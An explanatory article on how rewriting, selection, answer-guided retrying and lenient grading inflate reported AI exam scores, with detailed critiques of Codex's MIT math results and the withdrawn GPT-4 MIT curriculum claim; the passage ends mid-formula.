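# How reported AI success rates on exam problems depend on rewriting, selection and grading

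## What goes into a reported success rate

An AI system's success rate on an exam is the share of counted questions for which a grader accepted its answer as correct. Researchers and companies publish such rates for medical licensing exams, bar exams, university courses and mathematical olympiads. Most of the systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply to text. A student normally sits an exam once, as printed, and an outside examiner marks every answer. Researchers who test a model decide for themselves how the questions are worded, how many attempts the model gets, who marks the answers and which ones count. These choices can move the result by tens of percentage points.

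Current models score near the maximum on many exams. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón gave GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 models the January 2026 Spanish entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy (*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The best configuration answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%). Bruce reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (2026) that a model from the company OpenEvidence scored 100% on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) lists recent models at or just under the maximum of 15 points on Polish school-leaving essays in history.

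Results on written answers vary more and depend more on the marking. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, mixed essays by eight large and small models with essays by 42 Thai law students without telling the examiners. The models averaged 13.12 points out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that three models scored between 82% and 88% on business case questions when each marking criterion earned credit separately, and much lower when an answer had to meet all of them.

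### One question on its way to the percentage

Three identical balls lie touching on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them. A fourth identical ball rests on top. If each ball weighs P, what is the tension in the rope? This problem comes from PHYBench, a set of 500 physics questions up to Physics Olympiad level. It also appears in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks, or standard question sets for comparing models.

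A reported success rate depends first on which problems are selected for the test. Ansari and colleagues scored models on 100 of PHYBench's 500 questions and used only questions without images. Every evaluation selects its problems in some way, often for convenience. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 12.3% relied only on data that was easy to obtain. They give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence of how a model would do with harder numbers. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on these particular questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The same percentage can be reported as an estimate of either, but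 the margins of error differ.

Next, someone turns the question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. A prompt rewrite is any change that a person or program makes to the printed question's wording before the model answers. Some rewrites are easy to justify. For example, one question in Ansari and colleagues' review asked for the energy of a magnetic system without giving the energy formula. Two common conventions lead to answers that differ by a factor of four, so the reviewing physicist added the formula. Other rewrites amount to hints, especially if the person making them has already seen the model fail. A reader who has only the percentage cannot tell whether anyone rewrote the questions or whether the rewrites gave hints.

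The model then makes an attempt, which is one answer to one version of the question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Each question therefore has a probability of success, and these probabilities vary enormously. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three problems on which Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of success in a single attempt. The single-attempt rate, or pass@1, is the success rate when every question gets one attempt with a prompt that nobody adjusts afterwards. Ansari and colleagues average over four attempts (mean@4), which estimates the same quantity with less noise.

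If a model's answer is wrong, the researcher can record a failure or ask again. Answer-guided retrying means using the known correct answer to decide whether to ask again. Researchers usually report its results as pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k attempts is correct.

The answer then goes to a grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models in the physics review, gave the rope tension as P/(3√6). The answer key has √6·P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows that the two are equal, but PHYBench's grading program compares the form of the expressions and gave the answer zero. Graders also mark some wrong answers as correct, and the share of wrong answers they accept is called the false acceptance rate. Lenient grading means accepting answers that the exam's own marking rules would reject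 or mark down.

Grading rules can be more complicated than an answer key. Under the Thai bar's regulation, a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point out of 10, while a wrong conclusion with good reasoning earns 2 to 4. Trained examiners sometimes disagree on how to apply the regulation. When an essay reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law, two of Akarajaradwong and colleagues' examiners gave it 6 to 8 points and the third gave it 1 or 2.

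The last step is to calculate the rate, using the number of questions left after any exclusions as the denominator. The physicists' review cut the PHYBench denominator from 100 to 87 by removing questions with a faulty text or key, and it replaced the grading program with a language model that checks whether two answers are equivalent. The paper therefore reports four success rates for GPT-5.6-Sol on PHYBench: 26.5% (mean@4) and 34.0% (pass@4) before the review, and 90.2% and 95.4% after it. All four are calculated correctly, but someone who sees only one of them, in a headline or on a slide, cannot tell how many attempts were made, how the answers were graded or which questions were removed.

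### Several attempts at one question

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p, and that its attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5 and k = 5, the formula gives 97%. It should be applied to each question separately, because using an exam's average success rate overstates the result when questions differ in difficulty. If a model has p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0.1 on the other half, its single-attempt rate is also 50%, but its five-attempt rate is only about 70%. The extra attempts add little on the easy questions, which the model usually solves the first time, and it still often fails the hard ones.

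| Attempts (k) | Every question p = 0.5 | Half p = 0.9, half p = 0.1 | Blind guess among four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 59.0% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% | 94.4% |

The right-hand column describes someone who knows nothing, picks one of four options at random, and picks again whenever the answer key shows a miss. Five rounds of this produce 76%. (A guesser who avoided options already ruled out would need at most four rounds to reach 100%.)

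Real results look like the uneven exam. Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each. If each sample had had a 28.8% chance of success on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that how fast pass@k rises depends on how many problems have a success rate near zero. Treating attempts as independent can also overstate the gain from more samples. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates how much smaller the gain is when attempts tend to fail together, and notes that a model can't solve some problems however often it tries.

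Careful studies estimate pass@k from more than k attempts. Chen and colleagues generate n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k samples would include at least one correct one: 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With 3 correct samples out of 10 and k = 5, the result is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The simpler formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 83%, and underestimates on average. The calculation assumes independent samples from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. If a person rewords the question between attempts, the result is not pass@k in this sense, and no formula can recover the single-attempt rate from it.

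Retrying is not improper in itself. A student may draft five solutions and hand in the one that looks best, and a model may do the same. But the meaning of the success rate depends on how the submitted answer is chosen. Chen and colleagues drew 100 samples per problem from an improved version of Codex that solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. When they submitted the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the rate rose to 44.5%. When they instead chose the sample using the test programs that define a correct solution, it was 77.5%. The 44.5% is a fair success rate for a system that generates 100 samples and submits one, provided that the paper mentions the 100 samples. The 77.5% measures how often at least one of the samples was correct, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this by describing the chooser as "an oracle with prior knowledge of the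 unit tests".

Someone who guesses blindly five times and submits the most frequent guess still scores 25%, compared with 76% if they can check each guess against the answer key and stop at a correct one. Pass@k doesn't measure how well a system chooses among its answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines a sampling method that makes correct answers more likely but can still lead to worse final choices, because the probability of the strongest wrong answer rises even more. Exam candidates don't have an answer key, but some users can check answers. A programmer often has tests to run, and a mathematician may have a program that checks formal proofs. If the same check will be available when people use the system, the evaluation may also use it to pick the answer.

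Current models still show a gap between the two measures, even on easy material. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on families of four closely related elementary questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. They scored 100% when one correct answer in a family was enough, and averaged 85.8% when all four had to be correct.

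### Mistakes by the grader

Let s be the true success rate, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). On average the reported rate is then

s·a + (1 − s)·f.

If a model answers 60% of problems correctly and the grader accepts 98% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, the reported success rate will be about 69%. Right answers contribute 58.8 percentage points and wrong ones contribute 10.

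Grading errors tend to raise a weak model's score, because a lenient grader accepts some of its many wrong answers, and to lower a strong model's score, because a strict grader rejects some of its many right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true success rate at which the two errors cancel, f/(f + 1 − a), which is about 93% for the grader above. Below that rate, the reported score is too high. A grader that accepted no wrong answers but only 30% of right ones would turn a true 90% into 27%, a drop about as large as the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol's two mean@4 scores on PHYBench. Faulty questions explain part of that gap, but 40 of the 56 PHYBench failures that the physicists reviewed were grader errors.

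Anyone who knows a and f can undo the distortion by computing (reported rate − f)/(a − f). To estimate a and f, people have to mark a sample of the answers by hand. For a grader with a = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and a reported rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 hand-marked answers are needed to bring the full width of the margin of error below 10 points. The values measured for one model cannot safely be reused for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their order while the result appears quite certain.

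### Questions that drop out

Excluding questions distorts a success rate to the extent that the exclusions depend on whether the model answered correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly has a success rate of 60%. If evaluators remove 20 of its 40 failures, the rate rises to 60/80, or 75%, with no additional correct answers. Removing 20 questions at random would, on average, take out 12 successes and 8 failures and leave the rate at 60%.

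On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions by academic experts, GPT-5.6-Sol's mean@4 rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists reviewed the questions and excluded faulty ones. Averaged over the four attempts, accepted answers went from 95.5 out of 202 to 91.25 out of 116, so the whole rise comes from the smaller number of questions. There are good reasons for the exclusions, since a question with a wrong answer key cannot measure anything, and Ansari and colleagues point out that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly. But the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in a separate run. Any equally faulty questions that it had passed stayed in the count, so 78.7% may be somewhat too high. Their result for CMT-Benchmark, a set on condensed matter theory, is firmer in this respect, because they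 reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and dropped one, and the rate still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### Reproducible and valid

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. An exam score is reproducible if a second team with the same prompts, saved answers and marking rules gets the same percentage. The team needs the saved answers because a new run of the model may well produce different ones. Replicability is a stronger test, in which a new study collects its own data on the same question.

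Validity is different from reproducibility. Bean and colleagues describe construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. The zero for the rope tension is reproducible, since the grading program will return it every time, but it is worthless as evidence about mechanics. The blind guesser's 76% is also roughly reproducible if the next team uses the answer key to decide when to stop. A carefully marked single-attempt result may be valid but impossible to reproduce because the company has withdrawn the model. Publishing code and data therefore shows only whether the percentage follows from the procedure. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence on whether the procedure supports the claim.

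The evidence needed also depends on what a score is used to claim. Claiming that the model answered 795 of these 839 questions correctly requires little beyond a sound answer key and an accurate count. To claim that it is as competent as a doctor who scores 94.8%, the exam must also measure competence in models as it does in people. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested one part of that assumption by comparing question difficulty for candidates and models. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relation, and they caution against taking the models' scores as equivalent evidence of human competence.

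## Codex on university mathematics: questions rewritten until solved

In January 2022, a group led by Iddo Drori of MIT posted a preprint on how well Codex solves problems from MIT's largest mathematics courses, claiming perfect accuracy on 235 questions. *A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the version PNAS published that August, reported instead that Codex solved 81% of the questions automatically and that people prompted it by hand to solve the rest. The journal received the paper on January 3 and accepted it on June 13, so the claim changed during review.

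Codex receives the text of a question and writes a Python program, and whatever the program prints or returns when run counts as the answer. Many of the programs call SymPy, a Python package for symbolic algebra and calculus. Much of the difficulty lies in turning an English sentence into the right program, so the wording of the question matters a great deal. Wording still matters for later models. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) reworded questions that language models had answered wrongly, without changing the meaning, and the models then often got them right.

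### Rewriting by hand

According to the January preprint, the authors may prompt Codex interactively "until reaching the correct answer", and they tidy questions iteratively. They ran Codex at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next word. The same prompt then produces practically the same program every time, so a second attempt is useful only if someone changes the wording. Rewriting therefore provided the varied attempts that random sampling provides in pass@k, but the person rewriting could see the failed output and knew the right answer.

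Two members of the group had described this loop more plainly two months earlier, in *Solving Linear Algebra by Program Synthesis* (Drori and Verma, 2021). They tested Codex on 30 questions from MIT's linear algebra course and its textbook and 30 from a Columbia course, and reported perfect accuracy on both sets. In the caption of their first figure, they write that they transform the question and rerun Codex "until we get it correct". In one example, Codex's first program leaves out the projection that the question asks for. They reword the question to request the projection explicitly, and the second program gets it right. A third prompt adds a marker to make the result visible on the plot. They don't report how many prompts each of the other 59 questions took.

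In the mildest cases, rewriting a question gave very little help. One calculus question states that the half-life of cesium-137 is 30 years and asks how much of a 100-mg sample remains after 100 years. In Drori and colleagues' earlier appendix, the prompt consists of three short sentences: the half-life is 30 years, the initial amount is 100, find the amount after 100 years. The answer is 100 × 0.5^(100/30), or about 9.92 mg. The rewrite contains no mathematical hint, but a person has already picked out and labelled the relevant numbers. By June 2022 the group was using a newer version of Codex, which solved the original question with only an added instruction to write a program.

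Another question in the same appendix asks for the work done in stretching a spring 6 inches beyond its natural length, given that a force of 10 lb holds it 4 inches beyond that length. The rewritten prompt converts the inches to feet, names Hooke's law (force equals the spring constant times the stretch), gives the constant as 10/(1/3), and includes an instruction to integrate the force from 0 to 1/2. The integral of 30x over that range is 3.75 foot-pounds, which is correct. But a student given these instructions would only have to do the arithmetic, and Codex only had to translate them into Python.

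One rewrite produced a different question. The original task is to sketch the parabola y² = 12x with its vertex, focus, axis and directrix. The prompt is to find a second-order polynomial through the points (2, 3), (4, 3) and (6, −5), and Codex correctly gives −5 + 6x − x². This may be a clerical mix-up, but in the June appendix Drori and colleagues still list the question as solved with manual prompting.

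The preprint also replaces a proof with a plot. In one question, students must prove that a spiral lies on the cone z = √(x² + y²). The spiral's point at height t has t·sin 6t as its x-coordinate and t·cos 6t as its y-coordinate. For t ≥ 0 the proof takes one line, since x² + y² = t²(sin² 6t + cos² 6t) = t². Codex is instead prompted to plot the curve and the cone, and the plot counts as the solution.

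### Similarity scores in place of a count

The January preprint does not report how many rewrites a question needed. It gives a similarity score between the original question and the final prompt. To compute it, a language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v, treated as vectors:

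similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Drori and Verma introduced the measure explicitly to quantify human effort. They found a median of 0.80 for the MIT questions and 0.90 for the Columbia ones, and concluded that the questions needed only minor changes. In a companion paper from the same group, *Solving Probability and Statistics Problems by Program Synthesis*, Tang, Ke and colleagues (2021) report averages of 0.80 and 0.79 for two probability courses and draw the same conclusion.

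The similarity score compares only the first and last wordings of a question, so it doesn't measure how far the answer key guided the rewriting. Someone who tries twenty versions before succeeding with one that differs from the original by three words will get a score near 1, as will someone who succeeds with that version immediately.

Two texts can have a high similarity score and still pose different problems. A table in the PNAS paper by Drori and colleagues pairs new questions written by Codex with the most similar existing ones. It gives a similarity of 0.90 to two questions about four-digit integers, one asking how many have 2 as their hundreds digit (900) and the other how many have 2 as their thousands digit (1,000). In another pair, also at 0.90, one question asks for a combination of three vectors that gives the zero vector, and the other asks for a combination that gives a particular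 nonzero vector. If such different problems score 0.90, then a score of 0.80 between a question and its rewrite is weak evidence that the rewrite was minor.

The score also doesn't measure hints directly. Tang and colleagues openly describe three kinds of prompt. The first turns the question into a programming task. The second asks for a simulation, such as a program that deals a million poker hands and counts the two-pairs. The third gives a hint, either relevant theorems or a strategy. For example, Codex solved a question on conditional probability after they added an instruction to use Bayes' theorem. Choosing the theorem is often most of the work in such a question, but naming it takes two or three words and may not change the score much.

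### From perfect accuracy to 81%

The main text of the PNAS version drops the similarity scores and separates automatic from manual solutions, which is an improvement. Drori and colleagues sampled 25 questions at random from each of seven courses, for 175 in all. Six of the courses were at MIT, ranging from single-variable calculus to mathematics for computer science, and one was at Columbia. They added 15 questions from each of six topics in MATH, a collection of high school competition problems. These 90 questions brought the total to 265.

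They had already excluded questions that came with images or required proofs, so the 81% applies only to the remaining problems from introductory university courses. The paper doesn't report how many questions this removed. It calls the result human-level performance, saying that 81% is comparable to what students typically achieve on these problem sets, but it gives no student scores. MIT News repeated the claim without the exclusions when it summarized an *Inside Higher Ed* article as saying that the algorithm solves college-level mathematics problems at a human level.

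Codex first received each question unchanged or with standard additions, such as an instruction to write a program or to use SymPy. This zero-shot step solved 71% of the course questions. For each remaining question, the system added a worked example to the prompt: the most similar question Codex had already solved in the same course, together with its program. If this failed, it added a second example, and so on up to five. This few-shot step raised the rate to 81%. People then rewrote the remaining questions, or prompted Codex repeatedly until a plot looked right.

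| Method | Seven courses (175 questions) | MATH (90 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| GPT-3, few-shot, with step-by-step instruction | 30.8% | 42.2% |
| Codex, zero-shot | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Codex, up to five examples | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| Codex, with manual prompting | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row gives the January claim for a somewhat larger set of questions. Drori and colleagues still write that they solved all 265, 213 of them automatically. But the 81.1% rate corresponds to 142 of the 175 course questions and 73 of the 90 MATH questions, or 215 in total rather than 213. The 71.1% rate also doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 175, since 124 would be 70.9% and 125 would be 71.4%. These discrepancies are too small to affect any conclusion.

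### How the system knew that it had failed

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a critique, *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems* (2022), two weeks after the PNAS paper appeared. The question he presented as perhaps the most serious was how the system determined that its zero-shot answer was wrong before moving to the few-shot step. If it moved on only when Codex's program failed to run, that would be legitimate, because anyone can observe a crash without knowing the answer. But some programs would then have run and printed wrong answers, and the system would have had to stop there. Davis found no sign of this in the PNAS paper and thought it much more likely that the system consulted the recorded answer.

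Drori and colleagues write that in the few-shot step they add another example "if the generated code does not output the correct answer". Only someone with the answer key can apply that rule, so the procedure is answer-guided retrying, with up to six attempts per question: one without examples and five with a growing number of them. Davis had earlier written that, as far as he could see, the paper did not settle whether it worked this way. His 2023 paper, *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence*, describes the procedure as answer-guided without that doubt and calls the 81% figure "highly misleading". A 2023 paper on GPT-4 and the MIT curriculum used a similar loop, with a language model as the grader.

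The group also needed the answer key to choose the worked examples for the few-shot step, because these were questions from the same test that Codex had already solved. This is less of a problem, since an instructor who wants to use the system on new problems could easily have a stock of old ones with checked solutions. But with no answer key for a new problem, the instructor could not decide whether to add a third example by checking whether the second had produced the right answer.

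The retries account for about 10 percentage points on the courses (17 or 18 questions) and 9 on MATH (8 questions). Worked examples may still be useful to Codex. Measuring a proper few-shot success rate would have required giving every question, say, three examples from the start. The paper does not report such a rate, which could have been above or below 71%, since examples help with some questions and can mislead the model on others it would have solved without them. Davis advised throwing out the few-shot results or reading them "with a very large asterisk", which leaves the zero-shot 71% as the closest figure in the paper to a single-attempt rate.

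Even the 71% includes questions whose zero-shot prompts go well beyond standard additions. One question asks students to test the series Σ1/2ⁿ for convergence with the integral test. The prompt spells out the steps of that test, telling Codex to integrate the expression from 0 to infinity and print "converges" if the result is finite or "diverges" if it is infinite. The June appendix by Drori and colleagues classes the solution as "Automatic Zero-Shot", although the automatic additions that the paper describes, which concern the programming language, the package and the use of simulation, could not have produced this prompt.

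### What counted as a correct answer

The PNAS paper accepts an answer if the program prints or returns the correct solution. Davis objected that several accepted answers are not in the form the question asks for. One question in the paper's table of examples asks students to describe the graph of f(x, y) = 10 − √(x² + y²), and Codex produced a three-dimensional plot. Davis points out that the question presumably calls for a description in words, for instance that the graph is a cone that opens downward from its tip at (0, 0, 10). To write that, a student has to recognize that √(x² + y²) is the distance from the vertical axis and that the height therefore falls evenly in all directions, whereas software can plot the graph without this insight. The June appendix shows that the prompt also left out the word "Describe" and told Codex to plot the 3-D graph. The appendix classes this solution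 as automatic and zero-shot too.

Davis's second example is a calculus question on finding the derivative of f(x) = (x² − 1)/(2x − 3) "using the definition of a derivative". The definition is the limit of [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h as h approaches 0. Evaluating it takes some tedious algebra to cancel the h in the denominator, and gives (2x² − 6x + 2)/(2x − 3)². Codex's program calls SymPy's built-in differentiation command instead. Davis wrote that the system ignores the instruction to use the definition. Codex may never have received that instruction, since the prompt in the earlier appendix by Drori and colleagues contains only a request to find the derivative with SymPy. The final formula is the same, but the question tests the method, so an examiner would probably give few marks for the formula alone.

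The third example is worse, because the program does not solve the problem at all. The question is whether the alternating series Σ(−1)ⁿ⁺¹/n² converges, which it does because its terms alternate in sign and shrink steadily to zero. The Codex program that Davis quotes from the paper defines the sum and calls SymPy to find its limit. SymPy returns the sum unevaluated. The program does not use this result and ends, as it would for a divergent series, with the fixed text "The series converges."

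This solution came from the few-shot step, and Davis noticed that the worked example in the prompt had the same flaw. The appendix contains a program of this kind for the series Σ1/(n² + n + 1), which the group had accepted as a correct zero-shot solution. A loose marking rule had therefore let through a worthless program, which could then serve as a model for the next question. Because there are only two possible answers, copying the verdict from a similar question will often succeed. The June appendix has a different program for the alternating series, but it is not much better. The program prints "converges" unless SymPy identifies the sum as infinite, so a series that SymPy can't decide also counts as convergent.

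In multivariable calculus alone, at least eight of the 25 questions that Drori and colleagues sampled have an "automatic" solution with this kind of problem.

| Multivariable calculus question | Problem with the accepted solution |
|---|---|
| Describe the graph of 10 − √(x² + y²) | Reworded prompt; a plot instead of a description |
| Test Σ1/2ⁿ with the integral test | The prompt spells out the test |
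| Does Σ1/(n² + n + 1) converge? | The verdict is fixed text |
| Does Σ(−1)ⁿ⁺¹/n² converge? | "Converges" is the default output |
| Find the ellipse with given foci and eccentricity | The printed program cannot produce the recorded answer |
| Taylor polynomial of eˣ around 1, with n = 4 | The polynomial stops at the third power |
| Integrate sin(x)/x with a power series | The program integrates numerically |
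| Differential of ln(x² + y² + z²) | The recorded answer lacks dx, dy and dz |

Some of these are minor. A grader might well accept the numerical integral, which is correct to the four decimal places the question requires. The ellipse is harder to excuse. The recorded answer, (x − 1)²/81 + (y − 2)²/72 = 1, is right, but the program draws an ellipse centered on the origin with different axes. Either the appendix prints the wrong program or someone copied the answer from the key. In a similar case in the January preprint, the task is to find where the power series Σn·xⁿ converges. Codex's whole answer is a comment inside the program that gives the interval as [−1, 1], but the series diverges at both endpoints. The appendix records the solution as (−1, 1), which is correct but is not what Codex wrote.

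A program can also get the right answer by a wrong method. One single-variable calculus question asks how fast a sphere's volume is growing when its diameter is 80 mm, if its radius grows by 4 mm per second. The radius is then 40 mm, so the rate is 4π × 40² × 4 = 25,600π cubic millimeters per second. Codex's program uses 80 as the radius, which makes the result four times too large, but also omits the growth rate of 4, which makes it four times too small. The two errors cancel, and Drori and colleagues accepted the answer.

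The group knew about this danger. Tang and colleagues read every program for logical correctness because they had found that Codex once got a right answer by accident. The question was how likely a woman's twin boys are to be identical, given that a third of all twins are. The right answer is 1/2. Codex's program ignored the information that both children are boys, assumed that the two kinds of twins are equally common, and also got 1/2. Tang and colleagues did not count this as a solution. It would have counted under the rule in the later, more prominent PNAS paper, which is based only on the output.

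### Did GPT-3 get the same treatment?

Drori and colleagues compare Codex with GPT-3, an OpenAI model they describe as trained on text alone. One figure caption lists GPT-3's success rate of 18% alongside 71% and 81% for Codex, but only the 71% is directly comparable with GPT-3's result. With worked examples and the added sentence "Let's think step by step", GPT-3 reached 30.8%. Drori and colleagues do not state whether they kept adding examples for GPT-3 until it got a question right, as they did for Codex.

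GPT-3 apparently did not get the rewritten questions. The clearest evidence is the parabola question, where Codex was prompted for a polynomial through three points, but GPT-3's reply was about the vertex, focus, axis and directrix, which appear only in the original question. In their linear algebra paper, Drori and Verma report 0% for GPT-3 and 100% for Codex, and they do not mention rewording the questions for GPT-3.

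The marking was also uneven. The June appendix marks GPT-3's answer that the alternating series converges as incorrect, although Codex got credit for the same conclusion. The same thing happened with the series 1 + 3 + 5 + …, which both models called divergent. Drori and colleagues also made at least one error in GPT-3's favor, marking its wrong answer to the derivative question as correct. Both models got credit for the differential of ln(x² + y² + z²), although only GPT-3's answer was complete, with dx, dy and dz.

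None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap between the two models without examples, since each question in the course set is worth only about 0.6 percentage points. Codex also had a Python interpreter and SymPy, while GPT-3 had to calculate in words, but that difference is the paper's main idea, not a flaw in the comparison. The uneven treatment makes the exact size of the advantage unreliable, but writing programs almost certainly worked far better than answering in text with the models of 2022.

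### The authors' case and Davis's verdict

Drori and colleagues defend the prompt changes as minor edits that supply context any student in the course already has. This is fair for some questions. A question from MIT's probability course asks for the chance of a two-pair poker hand without explaining what a hand is, and Tang and colleagues added that it consists of five cards from a standard deck of 52. A student who didn't know this could ask. The defense fails for the spring question, where the prompt sets out the solution, and for the integral test question. Students learn Hooke's law and the integral test in class, but the exam is supposed to test whether they can recall them and see where they apply.

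Drori and colleagues were also unusually open with their material. They released a repository that, according to its description, contains all the questions and the code for all results, and the appendix prints the original question, the prompt, the program and the answer for each item. Most of the objections above rest on that appendix, and would have been much harder to make if the paper had published only its percentages. The appendix doesn't show the prompts that failed, so readers can judge how much the final wording helped but not how many wordings came before it.

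Davis also overstates his case when he writes that SymPy does the actual mathematical work "in all cases". The appendix includes a program that computes a cross product with ordinary multiplication and subtraction, and another in which Codex works out the partial derivatives of x²y³z⁴ itself and writes them into the code. But he is right about many of the calculus questions, where Codex's contribution is to find the right SymPy command.

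Davis calls the suspected use of the answer key "cheating", but explains in a footnote that he means the word in a technical sense and suspects sloppiness, not deliberate deception. He also calls the system a major advance on earlier ones and writes that "the program remains impressive" despite his objections. His complaint is about the paper and how its errors got past eighteen authors and the journal's reviewers. Drori and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

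## GPT-4 on the MIT curriculum: retrying until the grader accepts

Ten months after the PNAS paper on Codex, Drori and a partly new group of co-authors made a larger claim in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin and colleagues, 2023). They reported a perfect score for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on a random sample of questions from MIT's courses in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). The preprint appeared on June 15, 2023, and Drori withdrew it nine days later. As with Codex, the group used the official solutions to decide which questions to try again, but this time GPT-4 itself judged whether an answer matched the solution.

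The dataset covers 30 courses and eight degree programs. It contains 1,680 numbered questions from problem sets, midterms and final exams, which Zhang and colleagues split into 4,550 parts. The test set consists of 288 questions and excludes any with images. Images accompany 879 (23%) of the 3,825 parts for which the paper breaks down GPT-4's results. Without mentioning this exclusion, iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarizes an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, describes the finding as ChatGPT completing MIT's undergraduate curriculum in these subjects with 100% accuracy.

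### Five methods in a row

GPT-4 first answered all 288 questions zero-shot. A separate call to GPT-4 then compared each answer with the official solution and graded it from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as correct. Whenever an answer scored lower, GPT-4 tried the question again with the next prompting method, and the new answer was graded the same way.

The few-shot step put similar questions and their solutions into the prompt. The next step added chain-of-thought, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers. In the self-critique step, GPT-4 looked for mistakes in its previous answer and tried again. The last step put GPT-4 in the role of several experts on the subject.

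| Step | Reported rate | Questions left over | Newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.90 | 29 | 259 |
| Few-shot | 0.93 | 20 | 9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.95 | 14 | 6 |
| Self-critique | 0.97 | 9 | 5 |
| Experts | 1.00 | 0 | 9 |

The question counts are calculated from rounded rates, so they may be off by one or two. The table can't show that the added methods improve performance, as Zhang and colleagues claim. Accepted questions were never retried, so no later step could lower the rate, and repeating the same prompt would probably have raised it too.

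The group also published its code. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reprints the central loop in *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑* (新智元, 2023), an article on doubts about the perfect score. For each question, the program picks three experts. With each expert it collects up to five graded answers: one zero-shot, one few-shot, one with chain-of-thought and two after rounds of critique. Once the grader accepts an answer, the program starts over with the next expert, so each question gets between 3 and 15 graded answers.

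The second round of critique prompts GPT-4 to "provide feedback on the following incorrect answer". In ordinary self-critique, a model has to work out for itself whether it has made a mistake. Here the answer had already failed when graded against the official solution, and the prompt gave GPT-4 that information, which a student in an exam doesn't get.

### Why the rate approaches 100%

Suppose a model cannot solve a question and the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers. One attempt then has a 20% chance of passing. If the grader's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With 15 attempts, it is 96%.

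| False acceptance rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 96% |
| 33.6% | 34% | 87% | 99.8% |

Every success in this table is a wrong answer that the grader accepted. The bottom row uses the false-acceptance rate that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists for one language-model grader on competition mathematics. A capable model would pass sooner, but the success rate still tends towards 100% as long as the program keeps retrying and the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers.

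Acceptance also means less on hard questions. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and let a and f again be the shares of right and wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the program retries until the grader accepts, the chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

(1 − p)·f / [p·a + (1 − p)·f].

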